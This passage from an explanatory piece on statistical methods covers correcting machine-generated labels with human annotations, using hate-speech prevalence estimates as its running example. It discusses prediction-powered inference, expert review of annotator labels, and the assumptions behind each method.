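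Giving the flags less weight solves this. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) multiplies the predictions by a number λ chosen from the data. A λ of 0 uses only the hand labels, and a λ of 1 uses the predictions in full. The best value here is about 0.24. Egami and colleagues get the same effect by fitting a second model that predicts the human label from the classifier's output. Only about a quarter of flagged posts are hateful, so it would give a flagged post a g of about 0.25 instead of 1. The result is as precise as about 1,220 hand labels would be without the classifier. This gain is modest, and a comparison needs even more labels. With 1,000 hand labels in each of two years, the margin of error for the change between them would be about 1.1 points, too wide to detect a rise from 2% to 2.5%.

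Egami and colleagues found a similar pattern in tests on existing datasets. They used an older language model, flan-ul2, to label about 500 texts per dataset. Estimating each category's share by counting these labels gave an error of 35 percentage points for toxicity, where the model was 57% accurate, and 9 points for misinformation, where it was 78% accurate. Correcting with 100 hand labels removed almost all of this bias. The typical error was then 4.3 points for misinformation and 4.9 for toxicity, compared with 5.0 for both using the hand labels alone, so the model's labels added almost nothing for toxicity. Correction is still needed when accuracy is high. In a simulated regression with 90% accurate labels, uncorrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

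### What the correction assumes

The researcher must know each post's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero, but it can differ between posts. A researcher could label 500 flagged posts and 500 unflagged ones, as long as each post's weight reflects its chance of selection. But if annotators see only flagged posts, the unflagged ones have no chance of selection, and weighting can't account for the hateful posts that the classifier missed.

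The predictions must also come from a model that has not learned from the same hand labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor predictions only make the estimate less precise, whereas training on the same labels can make it invalid. For example, a classifier that had memorised its 1,000 training labels would seem to make no errors on those posts, so the correction would be zero. Researchers with few labels can divide them into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others. Egami and colleagues do this, and Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that a version of this method gives more precise results than setting some labels aside for training.

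The sample must represent the posts the study is about. Labels from last year can't correct this year's figure if the classifier's errors have changed. Correcting the average also doesn't improve individual decisions, so knowing that post B has a value of −1 doesn't help a moderator.

Finally, both methods treat the human labels as correct. The error in a model's count has two parts:

model's figure − true figure = (model's figure − annotators' figure) + (annotators' figure − true figure).

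The correction removes only the first part. Suppose the annotators would call 5% of the platform's posts hateful because they mistake some harmless dialect for abuse. The correction will move the classifier's 6.5% to 5%, not to the true 2%, and more labels will only narrow the margin around 5%. If another model had reported 2.5%, the correction would raise that nearly correct figure to 5%. A corrected comparison between dialect speakers and other people would also keep the annotators' bias.

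### Adding an expert

A researcher who distrusts the annotators can ask an expert to check some of their labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, apply the correction twice. A model scores every post, two annotators label a random sample, and an expert decides a random part of that sample. The corrected value is

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(m − g) + (RV/(πρ))(A − m).

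A is the expert's verdict, and m is a prediction of that verdict from everything known about the post, including the annotators' labels. V is 1 if the expert reviewed the post, and ρ is the chance that the expert reviews it once the annotators have labelled it.

Suppose annotators label 10% of posts and the expert reviews a quarter of those. For one post, g is 0.2, but both annotators call it hateful, which raises m to 0.7. Without an expert review, the post's value is 0.2 + 10 × 0.5 = 5.2. If the expert reviews it and says it isn't hateful, its value is 5.2 − 40 × 0.7 = −22.8. If the expert agrees with the annotators, its value is 5.2 + 40 × 0.3 = 17.2. Values this far outside the range 0 to 1 make sense only as part of an average, in which each reviewed post represents 40 posts.

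Chew and Williams tested the method on simulated data with 50,000 items, in which the true coefficient (the strength of the relationship between a characteristic and the label) was 1. The ordinary correction, using the majority label of two annotators, gave estimates that were much too low, and its 95% intervals never contained the true value in any of the three scenarios, because both annotators tended to mislabel the same difficult items. With the expert's verdicts included, the average error was close to zero and about 95% of the intervals contained the true value. The typical error was 17% smaller than with the expert's verdicts alone in the easiest scenario and 10% smaller in a more realistic one. In the hardest scenario, adding the annotators' labels made almost no difference.

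The annotators' errors distorted the overall count far less. The share based on their majority labels was off by less than one percentage point on average, because false yeses and missed cases nearly balanced. About 43% of the simulated items truly had the label. If only 2% had it, false yeses would probably outnumber missed cases, as they did for the classifier. A comparison based on the same labels may be badly wrong even when the count is right.

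The expert can be biased too. In another simulation, the expert was wrong about 7.5% of items on one side of the comparison and 2.5% on the other. The 95% intervals then contained the true value only 78% of the time.

### Correcting random mistakes without an expert

In *Surrogate Representation Inference for Noisy Text and Image Annotations*, Nakamura (2025) avoids the need for an expert by assuming that annotators make only random, independent mistakes.

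The method estimates each annotator's error rates from how the two annotators' labels agree within the groups the study compares. It then converts each label to a number, using the same kind of formula as the prevalence correction. Suppose both annotators catch 90% of hateful posts and wrongly label 10% of the others. A yes becomes (1 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.125, and a no becomes (0 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = −0.125. Multiplying the two annotators' values gives 1.27 for two yeses, −0.14 for a split and 0.02 for two noes. These products average exactly 1 over hateful posts and 0 over the others if the annotators' mistakes are independent. If both annotators mistake the same dialect for abuse, each harmless post in that dialect will count as 1.27 hateful posts.

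Nakamura tested this on 20,000 simulated items with two sets of human labels that were 85% to 95% accurate. The usual corrections stayed biased no matter how good the model's predictions were. The new method had less bias and smaller typical errors, but its standard errors were generally larger because it also had to infer the true labels. Because the simulation made the human errors random, it is good evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not that real annotators satisfy them.

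The paper also applies a simpler version of the method to 248,616 passages about immigration from speeches in the US Congress, 3,643 of which people had labelled. Using a classifier's predictions without correction exaggerated the difference in tone between Democrats and Republicans. The standard error was 0.003 with those predictions, 0.020 with the usual correction, and about a third lower than 0.020 with Nakamura's method. But this version assumes that the human labels are perfect, although the annotators' average alpha was only about 0.5, so it doesn't test how well the method handles human error on real texts.

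### When the assumptions are believable

Nakamura's assumptions are easier to believe for questions with clear answers than for hate speech, toxicity or emotion. Vague labelling rules can also undermine them. In Nakamura's example, researchers count a speech as favourable to immigration if it either values immigrants or supports looser restrictions, but the annotators require both, so they all miss the speeches that do only one. Nakamura proposes that researchers label about 100 texts themselves and test whether the annotators' mistakes are related to each other or to the text. This could expose a shared mistake, but a random sample of 100 posts from the platform would contain only about two hateful ones. Researchers would need to label many more posts, or deliberately include more that are likely to be hateful.

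Chew and Williams's method is easier to defend when someone has the authority or evidence to settle a case. If a study counts violations of a platform's policy, the policy team can act as the expert. The platform's records could show whether an account is a bot, and a clinical examination could show whether someone has schizophrenia. The expert should also review some posts on which the annotators agree, to catch mistakes they share.

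A study of people's reactions may not need an expert. Suppose a forum wants to know what share of its members would object to a typical post. It can ask one randomly chosen member about each sampled post. If 30% of members would object to a post, there is a 30% chance that the chosen member will, so the answer is right on average and the ordinary correction works. But these answers can't be used in the same way to count the posts that most members would object to, because this post should add nothing to that count but would add 0.3 on average.

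Chew and Williams's results on real comments show the difference. They used about 116,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had labelled for personal attacks, and studied how attacks relate to whether the writer was logged in. When they defined the right answer for each comment as the share of a separate panel of crowdworkers who saw an attack, single annotators' labels gave a coefficient that was wrong by 0.009 on average, and 98% of the intervals contained the target. When they defined it as the panel's majority verdict instead, single annotators' labels gave a coefficient that was wrong by 0.41, and none of the intervals contained the target.

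Random sampling is easier to arrange than agreement on what to measure, but it is harder on social media, where researchers can sample only the posts they can obtain and moderators may already have deleted the worst ones. A corrected figure then covers only the posts that remain. If moderators start deleting hateful posts faster, the figure will fall even if people write just as many.
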